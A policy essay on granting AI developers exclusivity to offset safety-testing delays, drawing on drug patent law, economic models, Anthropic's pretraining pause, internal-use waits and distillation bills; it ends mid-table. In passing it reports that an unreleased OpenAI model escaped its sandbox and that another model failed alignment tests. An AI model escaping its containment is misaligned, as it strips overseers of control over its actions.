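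Her main analysis covered 267 drugs and 6,572 pairings of a drug with a secondary patent application. She found that each additional secondary patent delayed generics by 10.6 months. The drugs had an average of 3.4 such patents before generics arrived, which suggests a total delay of about three years, or 22 percent of the time they spent without competition. Companies seem to get about as much extra time from secondary patents as from the average patent term restoration, which Congress gives them for testing and review.

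The estimate is uncertain. An earlier draft of Gupta (2021) put the delay at 18.3 months per patent and more than four years per drug. Multiplying by 3.4 also assumes every patent adds as much time as the borderline ones whose approval depended on the examiner. Overlapping patents would add less, and stronger ones might add more.

The HIV drug Kaletra shows that patent expiry dates can be a poor guide to when generics arrive. Its main patent expired in May 2014, and the first generic arrived in December 2016, about two and a half years later. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a systematic review, describes a 2012 study in which Amin and Kesselheim counted 108 patents connected with Kaletra and one of its ingredients and calculated that these could delay generics until at least 2028.

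### What the extra patents protect

Much of the public argument about evergreening relies on counts of listed patents. In a 2018 study that the same review summarizes, Robin Feldman found that 78 percent of new Orange Book records were for existing drugs, and concluded that companies were mostly recycling old medicines instead of creating new ones. But existing drugs always far outnumber new ones, which partly explains the high share, and the count includes patents that never delayed a generic. Her later study of top-selling drugs with patent extensions has a similar weakness. Durvasula and Ouellette point out that she measured nominal protection without accounting for successful challenges.

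Morris and Kresh, in *Pharmaceutical “Nominal Patent Life” Versus “Effective Patent Life,” Revisited*, checked Feldman's database against the dates generics went on sale. For 131 top-selling drugs from 2012, the average nominal term was 19.14 years and the average effective life was 13.35. They also report that patents and exclusivities listed more than two months after approval added 13.34 years to the nominal term but only 1.61 to the effective life.

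The second comparison is hard to accept as it stands because its two calculations can't have started from the same date. Subtracting the paper figures implies that the earlier protection ended 5.8 years after launch, while subtracting the practical figures implies 11.7 years. The comparison also leaves out the effect of secondary patents that companies list at approval. Morris and Kresh also found no correlation between the number of patents and effective life, but early challenges to valuable drugs can hide a delay in that kind of comparison.

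Erika Lietzan and the industry's main lobby group argue that later patents protect real improvements and that nominal patent terms overstate how long generics are delayed. The evidence on generic entry supports the claim about delay. Durvasula and Ouellette tested the claim about improvements by asking whether drugs with more patents were better drugs or had been harder to develop.

They found no relationship between the number of patents on a drug and the quality rating French regulators gave it, although fewer than half of the drugs had ratings. Drugs with more patents were not clearly prescribed more often in their first five years. They had more approvals for new forms, such as a tablet in place of a capsule, but not clearly more for new diseases or groups of patients. Each additional patent was associated with about 4 percent more clinical trials after approval, which was the most favorable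 result for the industry, but the trials may have produced the patents, or a drug's commercial success may have led to both.

Secondary patents also do not seem to make up for long or costly development. Drugs that took longer to reach the market had slightly more patents, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. If companies mainly used secondary patents to recover time lost to testing, the drugs with the longest delays should have had clearly more of them. Durvasula and Ouellette had no cost figures for individual drugs, though they cite evidence that development costs have been roughly stable since 2000.

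Companies don't appear to value all these patents highly. They let nearly half of the patents in the Orange Book lapse early, although keeping one in force costs a large company only $14,470 in total fees. A patent can still be useful before it lapses, because each one is another obstacle for a generic firm.

Gupta's findings partly support the industry. She found that drugs with more novel chemical structures got longer extensions, about six months more for each standard deviation of novelty. A novel structure doesn't necessarily make a drug better for patients, which may be why her result differs from the one based on French ratings. She also estimated that the extensions led to very few new drugs, and that consumers paid between $3.6 billion and $12.2 billion for each additional one. By comparison, recent estimates of the cost of developing a drug, including failures, start at about $1.5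 billion.

Generic and brand-name drug companies also fight nearly 300 court cases a year over Orange Book patents. Each side spends $4.3 million on a case that ends after the exchange of evidence, or $6.1 million on one that goes through appeal, so the total is between $2.6 billion and $3.7 billion a year. Durvasula and Ouellette estimate it at roughly $2 billion to $4 billion.

Some of that money brings a public benefit, because successful challenges let generics in sooner. A study that Hemphill and Sampat cite estimated that challenges to patents on blood pressure drugs saved consumers $42 billion between 2000 and 2008 and cost producers $32.5 billion. Still, it would be cheaper not to grant weak patents. Hemphill and Sampat suggest that the USPTO examine patents a second time when companies list them in the Orange Book. That looks manageable, since the 2023 edition had only 645 newly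 listed patents, while the office receives more than 600,000 applications a year.

Abolishing secondary patents would save less than critics may hope. In 2019, 60 percent of drugs still under patent had a primary patent in force, and these drugs accounted for 76 percent of sales.

### One exclusivity period in place of many patents

Durvasula and Ouellette doubt that patent law can solve the problem, because companies have to apply for patents before anyone knows whether the drug works. They propose that the FDA grant a single period of exclusivity at approval. In return, the company would promise not to use its patents against generics once the period ended.

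Everyone would then know when generics could arrive, and testing would not shorten the protection. In 2013 a bill along these lines, the MODDERN Cures Act, had 95 House cosponsors, split almost evenly between the parties. It offered 15 years of protection to drugs that addressed an unmet medical need.

To show how Congress might choose the length, Durvasula and Ouellette compare four invented drugs. Each has a 10 percent chance of success and a useful life of 20 years, and 30 percent of its value to patients is lost while exclusivity keeps the price high. They value each additional year of life at $100,000. If *p* is the chance of success, *t* the years of exclusivity, *π* the yearly profit and *c* the cost of development, a company develops the drug when

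*p* × *t* × *π* ≥ *c*.

With *v* as the drug's yearly value to patients, the expected net benefit to society is

*p* × *v* × (20 − 0.3*t*) − *c*.

| Drug | Yearly value to patients | Yearly profit | Development cost | Exclusivity needed to make it profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8.5 billion | $800 million | $300 million | 3.75 years |
| B | $3.6 billion | $500 million | $600 million | 12 years |
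| C | $500 million | $750 million | $200 million | 2.67 years |
| D | $200 million | $800 million | $400 million | 5 years |

Drug D would make money for its developer but would cost more to develop than its small benefit is worth to society. Durvasula and Ouellette would therefore require a drug to improve on existing treatments by some minimum amount. Five years of exclusivity would be enough for drugs A and C, and ten years would raise their cost to patients without producing another drug. With 15 years, a company would also develop drug B, for an expected net benefit of $4.98 billion, but patients would lose $2.7 billion from the longer exclusivity on A and C.

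Durvasula and Ouellette compare only periods of 5, 10, 15 and 20 years. In the same model, 12 years would be enough to make drug B profitable. The benefit from B would rise to $5.3 billion and the loss on A and C would fall to $1.9 billion, so society would gain $3.4 billion compared with a five-year period, instead of $2.3 billion. The drugs in the model are invented, so Congress can't use these numbers to determine the right period. But Durvasula and Ouellette also suggest 12 years as a starting point, because biologics already get 12 and other drugs now average about the same.

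The plan's main weakness is that companies could choose whether to join. Hemphill told Congress in 2014 that companies would join only if they expected less than 15 years of protection from their patents, which would make the 15 years "a floor, not a ceiling". Durvasula and Ouellette accept the risk but think a compulsory system would breach a World Trade Organization agreement and face a constitutional challenge.

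They would instead penalize companies that stayed out. A drug outside the system would lose its other exclusivities, including those for rare diseases and pediatric trials. Medicare could negotiate its price much earlier, or refuse to pay for it. Almost every company would probably join under that pressure, but Congress might find the plan harder to pass than the 2013 bill, which offered most companies more years than they were getting and included no penalties.

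## What a testing delay costs a frontier AI developer

A drug is on the market for an average of 13 years before the FDA approves the first generic, so a company that loses a year to testing still has most of the drug's earning years ahead. But a frontier model may be out of date within a year of release. Compensating exclusivity usually adds time at the end of a product's protected period, when an AI model may no longer earn much.

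### When added time can repay a delay

Suppose a product's profit falls at a steady rate *d* as better products appear, and the company discounts future money at a rate *r*. The present value of each later year's profit then shrinks at the combined rate *k* = *r* + *d*. Time starts on the day the company could have begun selling without the testing requirement. The product's total value is the present value of all the profit it would earn if its protection never ended.

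A delay of *D* years costs the company the first *D* years of profit, which make up this share of the total value:

1 − e^(−*kD*).

An extension of *x* years, starting in year *T* when protection would otherwise have ended, gives back

e^(−*kT*) × (1 − e^(−*kx*)).

The factor e^(−*kT*) is the share of the total value that is still to come in year *T*. Even an endless extension cannot return more than this, so if the delay costs more, no extension can repay it. If the delay costs less, the extension needed is

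*x* = −ln[1 − e^(*kT*) × (1 − e^(−*kD*))] / *k*.

The table applies the formula to a drug with steady profits and to an AI model whose profit halves every six months. Both companies discount at 10 percent a year. The inputs are illustrative, though the drug's 13 years match the average.

| | Drug, one-year delay | AI model, 30-day delay | AI model, 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rate *k* | 0.10 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
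| Protection would otherwise end after | 13 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Share of total value lost to the delay | 9.5% | 11.5% | 30.7% |
| Share still to come when protection ends | 27.3% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Extension needed | 4.3 years | 5.7 months | No extension is enough |

The drug company needs more than four extra years to make up for one, while American law gives back a year at most.

For the AI model, the extension needed grows much faster than the delay. A 13-day delay, the same length as the one for GPT-5.6 in June, would require an extension of about two months. A 60-day delay would require more than two years, and no extension could make up for a delay longer than about 63 days.

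These results assume that without the extension the model would earn nothing after the first year, and that with it the company would keep all the remaining profit. Some customers would stay with the original model even if copies were available, so the extension would add less profit than these results suggest.

The results also depend on how soon others would copy the model. If protection would otherwise end after six months instead of a year, an extension of about 8.4 months would make up for the 90-day delay, because the model would still be earning well when the extension began. The case for exclusivity is therefore weakest when a model becomes obsolete before anyone copies it.

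### How quickly a model loses its value

The best public evidence on the commercial life of models comes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of the company's current revenue came from models no more than six months old.

If Anthropic had released models at an even pace, and each had started with the same revenue, that share would mean that a model's revenue halves every 2.6 months. But *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue for the first half of the year rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $16.3 billion in 2026. In a company growing that fast, new models bring in most of the revenue even if customers stay with the old ones for a long time. If each new model's starting revenue rose in line with this growth, the halving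 time would be 14.4 months.

The true figure is probably in between. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that growth slowed in the third quarter. Slower growth explains less of the 80 percent. The next table changes only the halving time in the AI example.

| Profit halves every | Extension to repay 30 days | Extension to repay 90 days | Longest delay that any extension could repay |
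|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 months | None is enough | None is enough | 4 days |
| 6 months | 5.7 months | None is enough | 63 days |
| 14.4 months | 2.0 months | 6.4 months | The whole protected year |

At the slow end, compensating a developer for a 90-day delay would be quite feasible. A legislator setting the length of an exclusivity period would therefore need much better data than one company's prospectus provides, and the data should cover profit rather than revenue, since the two can fall at different rates.

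Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half every 3.2 months. A developer that had to match the market price for its model's level of ability would have to cut its price just as quickly. Its profit might fall more slowly, because its running costs fall too and lower prices bring in more use.

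Competitors also catch up quickly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of these companies and was explaining why a delay was a real sacrifice, so he had some reason to make the leads sound short. Still, many Chinese models are open-weight, so his estimate roughly indicates how soon customers might be able to run a comparable model without paying the original developer.

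Neither measure shows how much a developer would lose by waiting. When Anthropic releases a new model, many customers of its older models switch to it, so part of the revenue the older models lose goes to the new one. If the new model is late, those customers may keep paying for the old one. A drug company waiting for its first approval often has no earlier product to sell to the same patients.

### Three kinds of delay

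*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes three delays that safety rules can cause: to a model's release to customers, to its use inside the company, and to the training of later versions. A release delay costs sales. A delay to internal use slows the company's research, because developers now rely on their own models for much of it. A training delay has no immediate effect on sales but may make the next model late.

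The rules proposed in Congress mostly apply to release, while the best-documented recent delays affected training and internal use, so the costs of those delays are weak evidence of what 90 days of pre-deployment safety testing would cost.

#### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. No incident prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects,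 according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the six-week delay. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow it down relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei adds that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Neither he nor the reports on the prospectus give a dollar figure for the delay.

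EconoTimes reports Anthropic's revenue as $33.2 billion for nine months, which leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, losing all sales for six weeks would cost $7.7 billion, which is a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. But Anthropic's current models stayed on sale, so the delay will cost it only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. If a new model raised revenue by a fifth, for example, releasing it six weeks later would cost about $1.5 billion in sales. Profit would fall by less, since Anthropic would also save the cost of serving those customers.

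The cost could be lower still. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. There is no evidence of this, but an outsider cannot easily rule it out. A government that paid for delays would need to see the company's training schedule to know how much time the company had lost.

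#### The 14-day wait

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it internally in research aimed at making future models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long such measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Its median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) are as follows.

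| Measure | Effect on full automation of AI research | Effect on automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and kept doing research, so by January it should know how to train a better model than it could have trained in November.

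The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse, but the delays add up from one model to the next.

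All these figures come from one forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and they measure time rather than money. Critics consider the delays much too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that the 14-day offer left him nearly speechless (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). For a developer worried about its competitive position, the same estimates are reassuring, because a company that fell two to four weeks behind would lose only part of a lead that lasts a few months.

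#### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI has had delays in both training and release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters story of September 28, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

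Customers who were waiting for a better model therefore got one within weeks of the original date. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost revenue. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime and had more demand for that model than it could handle. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough computing power for existing ones, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

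A developer that is already turning customers away loses less from a late release, because it could not have served many more people. The exception is a new model that needs less computing power to run, which would let the company serve more customers with the same chips.

Any compensation scheme would also have to settle which delays count. In the GPT-6.1 case, OpenAI lost the time because its model failed, and the tests may have taken only a small part of it. If a law counted every day between the end of training and release, a developer could earn exclusivity for the weeks it spent fixing its own mistakes. Drug law is similarly lenient toward slow trials.

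### Delays that every developer shares

The repayment formula assumes that rivals keep releasing models while the tested model waits. A rule that delays every developer equally would largely remove this problem. If the rival with the better June model in the opening example also has to wait 90 days, its model comes out in September, and the company that tested first still leads for about three months.

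If the rule delays every developer by 90 days, each company receives the same profits 90 days later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, it loses 2.4 percent of what the model would have earned in its protected year. If only one company waits, and profit halves every six months, the loss is about 40 percent. About three weeks of added exclusivity would make up for the shared delay, but no extension could make up for a delay that only one company faces. The 2.4 percent may be an overestimate, because older models would sell for longer while customers waited for new ones.

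Two economists, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, have built a model that shows the same contrast for pauses in development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to improve their AI. If *A* is a company's own capability and *B* is its rival's, its profit at any moment is

e^(*αA* − *βB*), with *α* > *β* > 0.

Profit therefore rises with the company's own progress and falls with its rival's. Developing at full speed for a year adds one unit to a company's capability. If a company pauses for *D* years while its rival continues, its later profit is e^(−*αD*) times what it would have been if neither had paused. If both pause, the multiplier is e^(−(*α* − *β*)*D*). With illustrative values of 1.5 for *α* and 1.4 for *β*, a three-month pause lowers a company's later profit by 31 percent if it pauses alone and by 2.5 percent if both companies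 pause.

The one-sided loss lasts as long as the rival keeps going at full speed, because neither company can go faster. A real company could try to catch up by buying more computing power or copying what its rival had learned, so its loss might shrink over time.

Fudenberg and Koh also include the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The risk arises when the more capable AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies would have a selfish reason to accept a shared delay, even without a reward. But the model has only two companies, and both understand the risk. A real developer might underestimate it or hope that a competitor will slow down instead.

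#### Why developers do not simply wait together

Companies often describe the fear of falling behind as the main obstacle to slowing down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but wants the rest of its proposals for slowing down to apply to the whole industry.

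Anthropic then went ahead with its six-week delay without waiting for the others. Developers will evidently accept some one-sided delay, at least when it is short and they choose the timing. Legislators should therefore be careful about treating developers' complaints as proof that every delay needs compensation. But a company's willingness to wait six weeks before training does not show that it would wait 90 days with a finished model ready to sell.

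An American law could delay domestic competitors equally, but it would not by itself delay models sold only abroad. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind, a 90-day wait for American releases would use up a quarter to a half of the American lead. The law could protect American developers at home by requiring the same tests of foreign models sold in the United States. But those developers would still lose part of their lead in other countries, and regulators would find it hard to stop Americans from downloading a foreign open-weight model.

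If research continues as usual, a fixed 90-day wait makes every American release 90 days late, so this loss doesn't grow with each new model. It grows only if the wait also slows the development of the next model, as in the forecasts for waits on internal use.

Unequal rules within the United States could cause similar problems. For instance, a revenue threshold might let a small company release its model immediately while a larger competitor waited. Even under equal rules, the first model with a new dangerous ability may take longer to test, as pioneering medical devices did. If exclusivity is justified here, it is as compensation for that extra time, since the standard wait affects all developers about equally.

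#### Using a model before its release

Before a developer is allowed to sell a model, it can still use the model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. If so, a few months of internal use may be worth more to a developer than a few months of sales, and a rule that delays only the release would still allow internal use.

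Regulators could extend the wait to internal use. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version of its model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because anyone can check whether a model is on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, lists unsanctioned deployment, such as deployment inside the company, as one of five major challenges for such a system.

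Delaying only a model's release could also make the race harder to control. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a company's progress only after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds and makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. A mandatory 90-day wait would add to that lag unless evaluators told competitors, or at least the government, what the developer had built. A developer that used the model during those 90 days to build the next one could end the wait further ahead in research than it began, and would then have a weak claim to exclusivity as compensation.

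## What an exclusive right over an AI model could cover

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original and relies on the original's trials, so the FDA can tell which product is the copy and delay its approval. Other companies can still sell different drugs for the same disease. A rival AI model is usually not a copy, because its developer trains it separately and, under a testing law, would have to test it separately too. If Congress told a regulator to keep copies of Anthropic's latest model off the market for six months, the rule would not block OpenAI's competing model.

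Congress would therefore have to choose what the right forbids. It could lengthen patents on AI techniques, bar rival models of similar ability, forbid copying, or give a developer sole use of its test data or the sole right to serve some customers. The choice would affect how much the right is worth. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $184 million a day, a right that raised sales by 10 percent for 90 days would bring in an extra $1.7 billion or so.

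### Longer patents on AI techniques

A patent on a training method lets its holder stop others from using the method, including a company that discovered it independently. Congress could extend such a patent when a model built with the method goes through required testing, much as it does for drug patents.

Time added to a patent to make up for a testing delay would start about 20 years after the patent application. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar of profit earned then is worth about 15 cents today, and the patent would earn that profit only if companies still used the technique. A 90-day delay would also do little harm to the patent, since it is about 1 percent of a 20-year term.

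Developers have other reasons not to rely on patents. Patent applications are usually published, so rivals could learn the method, and the owner would struggle to prove that they used it because they train models in their own data centers. Leading developers probably also use many of each other's methods, so a lawsuit would invite a countersuit. Small companies with no patents to trade would be the easiest to sue. And if the patented method made models safer, a longer patent would slow its adoption by other developers.

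### A bar on rival models of similar ability

The nearest precedent is the FDA's exclusivity for rare-disease drugs. Ordinary data exclusivity does not stop a rival that runs its own trials, but for a rare disease the FDA generally has to reject that rival's application too. Syed (2025), in *Does Pharma Need Patents?*, suggests calling this "product exclusivity". It still covers only one drug, whereas a bar on AI models of similar ability would be like keeping every other effective blood pressure medicine off the market because one company had finished its trials first.

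For a developer, this would be by far the most valuable of the possible rights, and its customers would pay for it. In a textbook model named after the economist Antoine Cournot, identical companies each decide how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. With *n* sellers, the price exceeds cost by

(*a* − *c*) / (*n* + 1),

where *a* is the most any buyer would pay and *c* is the cost of serving one more. With five sellers, the markup is a sixth of the gap between *a* and *c*. With one seller it is half the gap, and that company sells 40 percent less than the five did together. Real models differ in quality, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what a temporary monopoly would do.

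A regulator would also have to decide how similar a rival's model must be to the protected one to be barred. This could be hard to judge, because one model may be better at programming and worse at biology than the other. If clearly better models were exempt, a rival could avoid the bar by making its model more capable, and a safety law should not encourage that.

If only the first developer got exclusivity, a few days could decide who got the market, and each developer would have a reason to rush its safety tests. Syed argues that drugs arriving within about two years of the first in their class probably come from companies that were in the same race, and he would give them strong exclusivity too. The leading American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so by his reasoning almost none of them should be shut out.

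Customers would have no substitute if the protected model became unavailable. If Anthropic had held exclusive rights to models at Fable's level when the government suspended Fable in June, customers could not have switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and would have had no comparable model for 19 days.

### Distillation under current law

Protection against copying would still let rivals develop similar models independently. A company can copy a model by stealing its weights, which is already a crime, or by distillation, which requires only the model's answers. In distillation, the company sends a stronger model many prompts and trains its own model on the responses. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts at a task and use the grades in training.

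In February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). That is roughly 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary customer's. In July, a senior White House official accused one of the three labs, Moonshot AI, of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

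American companies distil each other's models too. Elon Musk testified during his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do this.

Sokhansanj goes through the laws a developer might use and finds that most of them fit badly:

- Copyright protects a model's software code, which distillation does not copy. Text that an AI system writes without enough human authorship has no copyright.
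- A company that trains on a model's answers does not thereby use a patented method.
- A trade secret has to be secret, and anybody with an account can see ordinary answers. A federal appeals court did let a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes go ahead, but that case involved a private database and an allegation of copied code.
- Distillation often breaks the developer's terms of service. However, since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking such terms is not generally enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

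The hacking law may still apply if a user returns under a false identity after the developer has cut them off. In a comparable case, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used other people's credentials to get past the login on a public state website. So current law is more likely to punish a distiller for how it got access than for what it learned.

### The distillation bills in Congress

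The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would go further. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a markup on April 22, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. Four senators introduced a similar bill on August 5, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act.

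Both bills define a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Extraction counts as an attack if the extractor bypasses access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms of service that forbid such use. The last condition lets a developer widen its legal protection by rewriting its terms. The government may infer the extractor's purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the activity or the use of coordinated accounts.

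Under the Senate bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers. It would then put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president would have to freeze their American assets unless he issued a waiver. The bill applies only to foreigners, including those in friendly countries, so a start-up in Paris that trained a commercial model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could face the same sanctions as a Chinese lab.

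Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but wants it narrowed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. A milder House bill from October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards against distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, the institute would first have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. If Congress does not pass these bills before its session ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

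None of the bills makes protection depend on testing. The House and Senate bills would protect every closed American model, with no end date. Congress could limit protection to models that have completed their tests, but foreign labs could then copy untested models, whose dangers nobody has measured, without risking sanctions.

It is also unclear how much developers lose to distillation. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican who sponsored the October bill, told Johnson he feared that foreign rivals could stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10 percent of the spending, but he gave no source for the figures. There is reason for caution, because Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's most powerful models, compared with 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. Before Congress creates stronger rights, Sokhansanj wants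 the government to study whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities or removes safeguards.

### Sole use of the test data

Data exclusivity is the part of drug law most directly tied to testing, and Syed, who teaches law at Berkeley, wants to make it the main protection for new drugs. He argues that a drug company produces two kinds of knowledge: knowledge of a compound, and evidence that the compound is safe and effective in people.

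Only about one in a thousand candidate compounds reaches human trials, but each step of the search is relatively cheap. Society benefits when many companies search independently, so Syed sees no special need for patents at this stage. Drugs that enter trials have better odds, with between one in ten and one in five winning approval, but trials cost much more. Even by the industry's preferred estimates, trials account for around 70 percent of development costs.

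Syed thinks the real reason drugs need protection is that a generic firm pays far less than this cost. A patent on the compound addresses this gap only indirectly, and companies' fights over the patent then produce evergreening. He would let a company choose between patents and exclusivity over its data, with stronger exclusivity for drugs that offer a significant advance. He does not say how long the exclusivity should last, and thinks the search for an ideal length is probably hopeless.

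His argument is persuasive for drugs, but it gives AI developers little support. Most of the cost of a frontier model probably comes from research and training rather than safety tests. More importantly, a rival cannot use the results to show that its own model is safe. Evidence that Claude refuses to help build a weapon does not show that a GPT model will refuse, so a sensible regulator would make OpenAI run the tests whether or not Anthropic had exclusive rights to its data. Data exclusivity would therefore not delay rivals, because they could not rely on another developer's tests as generic drug firms do.

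Open-weight models are the exception. If ten companies offer the same model and one pays to test it, the other nine can benefit from the results. A regulator could temporarily refuse to let them rely on those results, so they would have to test the model themselves or pay for access to the results. This would be less harmful than letting one company become the only seller, as happened with colchicine.

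### Safety findings that rivals need

Rivals could learn more from a test's methods and findings than from its score. An evaluator may find a type of prompt that reveals a hidden ability, or trace deceptive behavior to a common training technique. If the developer had sole use of such a discovery, rivals might keep selling models with a fault that somebody already knew how to fix.

Syed would grant exclusivity only to companies that give up the secrecy of their trial data. Morten's condition for patent extensions is similar. Drug data can usually be published, but publishing a working method of getting past a model's safeguards could help attackers. Developers might have to share such findings only with evaluators and each other.

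Syed also proposes "testing exclusivity", which would start with the first human trial and stop other companies from testing the same or a very similar drug. This avoids paying for the same trial twice. Testing exclusivity would be a mistake for AI, because a second team examining the same model may notice something the first team missed.

Competitors that exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. Sokhansanj suggests explicitly exempting the sharing of information about distillation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in this year's defense policy bill, though the word "sought" in the headline suggests that it did not last. Developers would need similar protection to exchange safety findings.

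### Paying to use another company's tests

A developer has less reason to look for discoveries if it has to give them to competitors for free. Pesticide law offers a solution by letting a company's rivals use its data if they pay.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Pesticide Registration Manual* sets out the rules for pesticide test data. Data supporting a new active ingredient are exclusive for ten years after the agency first registers the pesticide. After that, a competitor may rely on them if it offers to compensate the company that submitted them. The duty to pay ends 15 years after submission. If a company submitted a study two years before registration, the study would be exclusive for 12 years after submission, and competitors could use it for a fee for the next three.

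A dispute over price need not keep the competitor's product off the market, because the agency can go ahead with the application once the competitor certifies that it has made an offer. If the two companies cannot agree, an arbitrator decides, and courts can review the decision only for fraud or similar misconduct. A competitor that refuses to take part or doesn't pay can lose its registration.

Congress did not give the arbitrators a formula for setting payment. Companies that own data have argued that it should reflect the value of getting to market sooner, while their competitors have wanted to pay only a share of the cost of the tests. These amounts can be very far apart when a cheap test opens a profitable market.

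REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, gives newcomers access to existing test data sooner. Manufacturers of the same substance normally register it jointly, and a newcomer must ask whether data already exist before running its own tests. The newcomer may not repeat a study on vertebrate animals. The owner of the existing study can claim a share of its cost, but the newcomer can get permission to refer to the study even if the two cannot agree. After 12 years, the newcomer can use the study free of charge.

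| Type of product | When a later company may rely on the data | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
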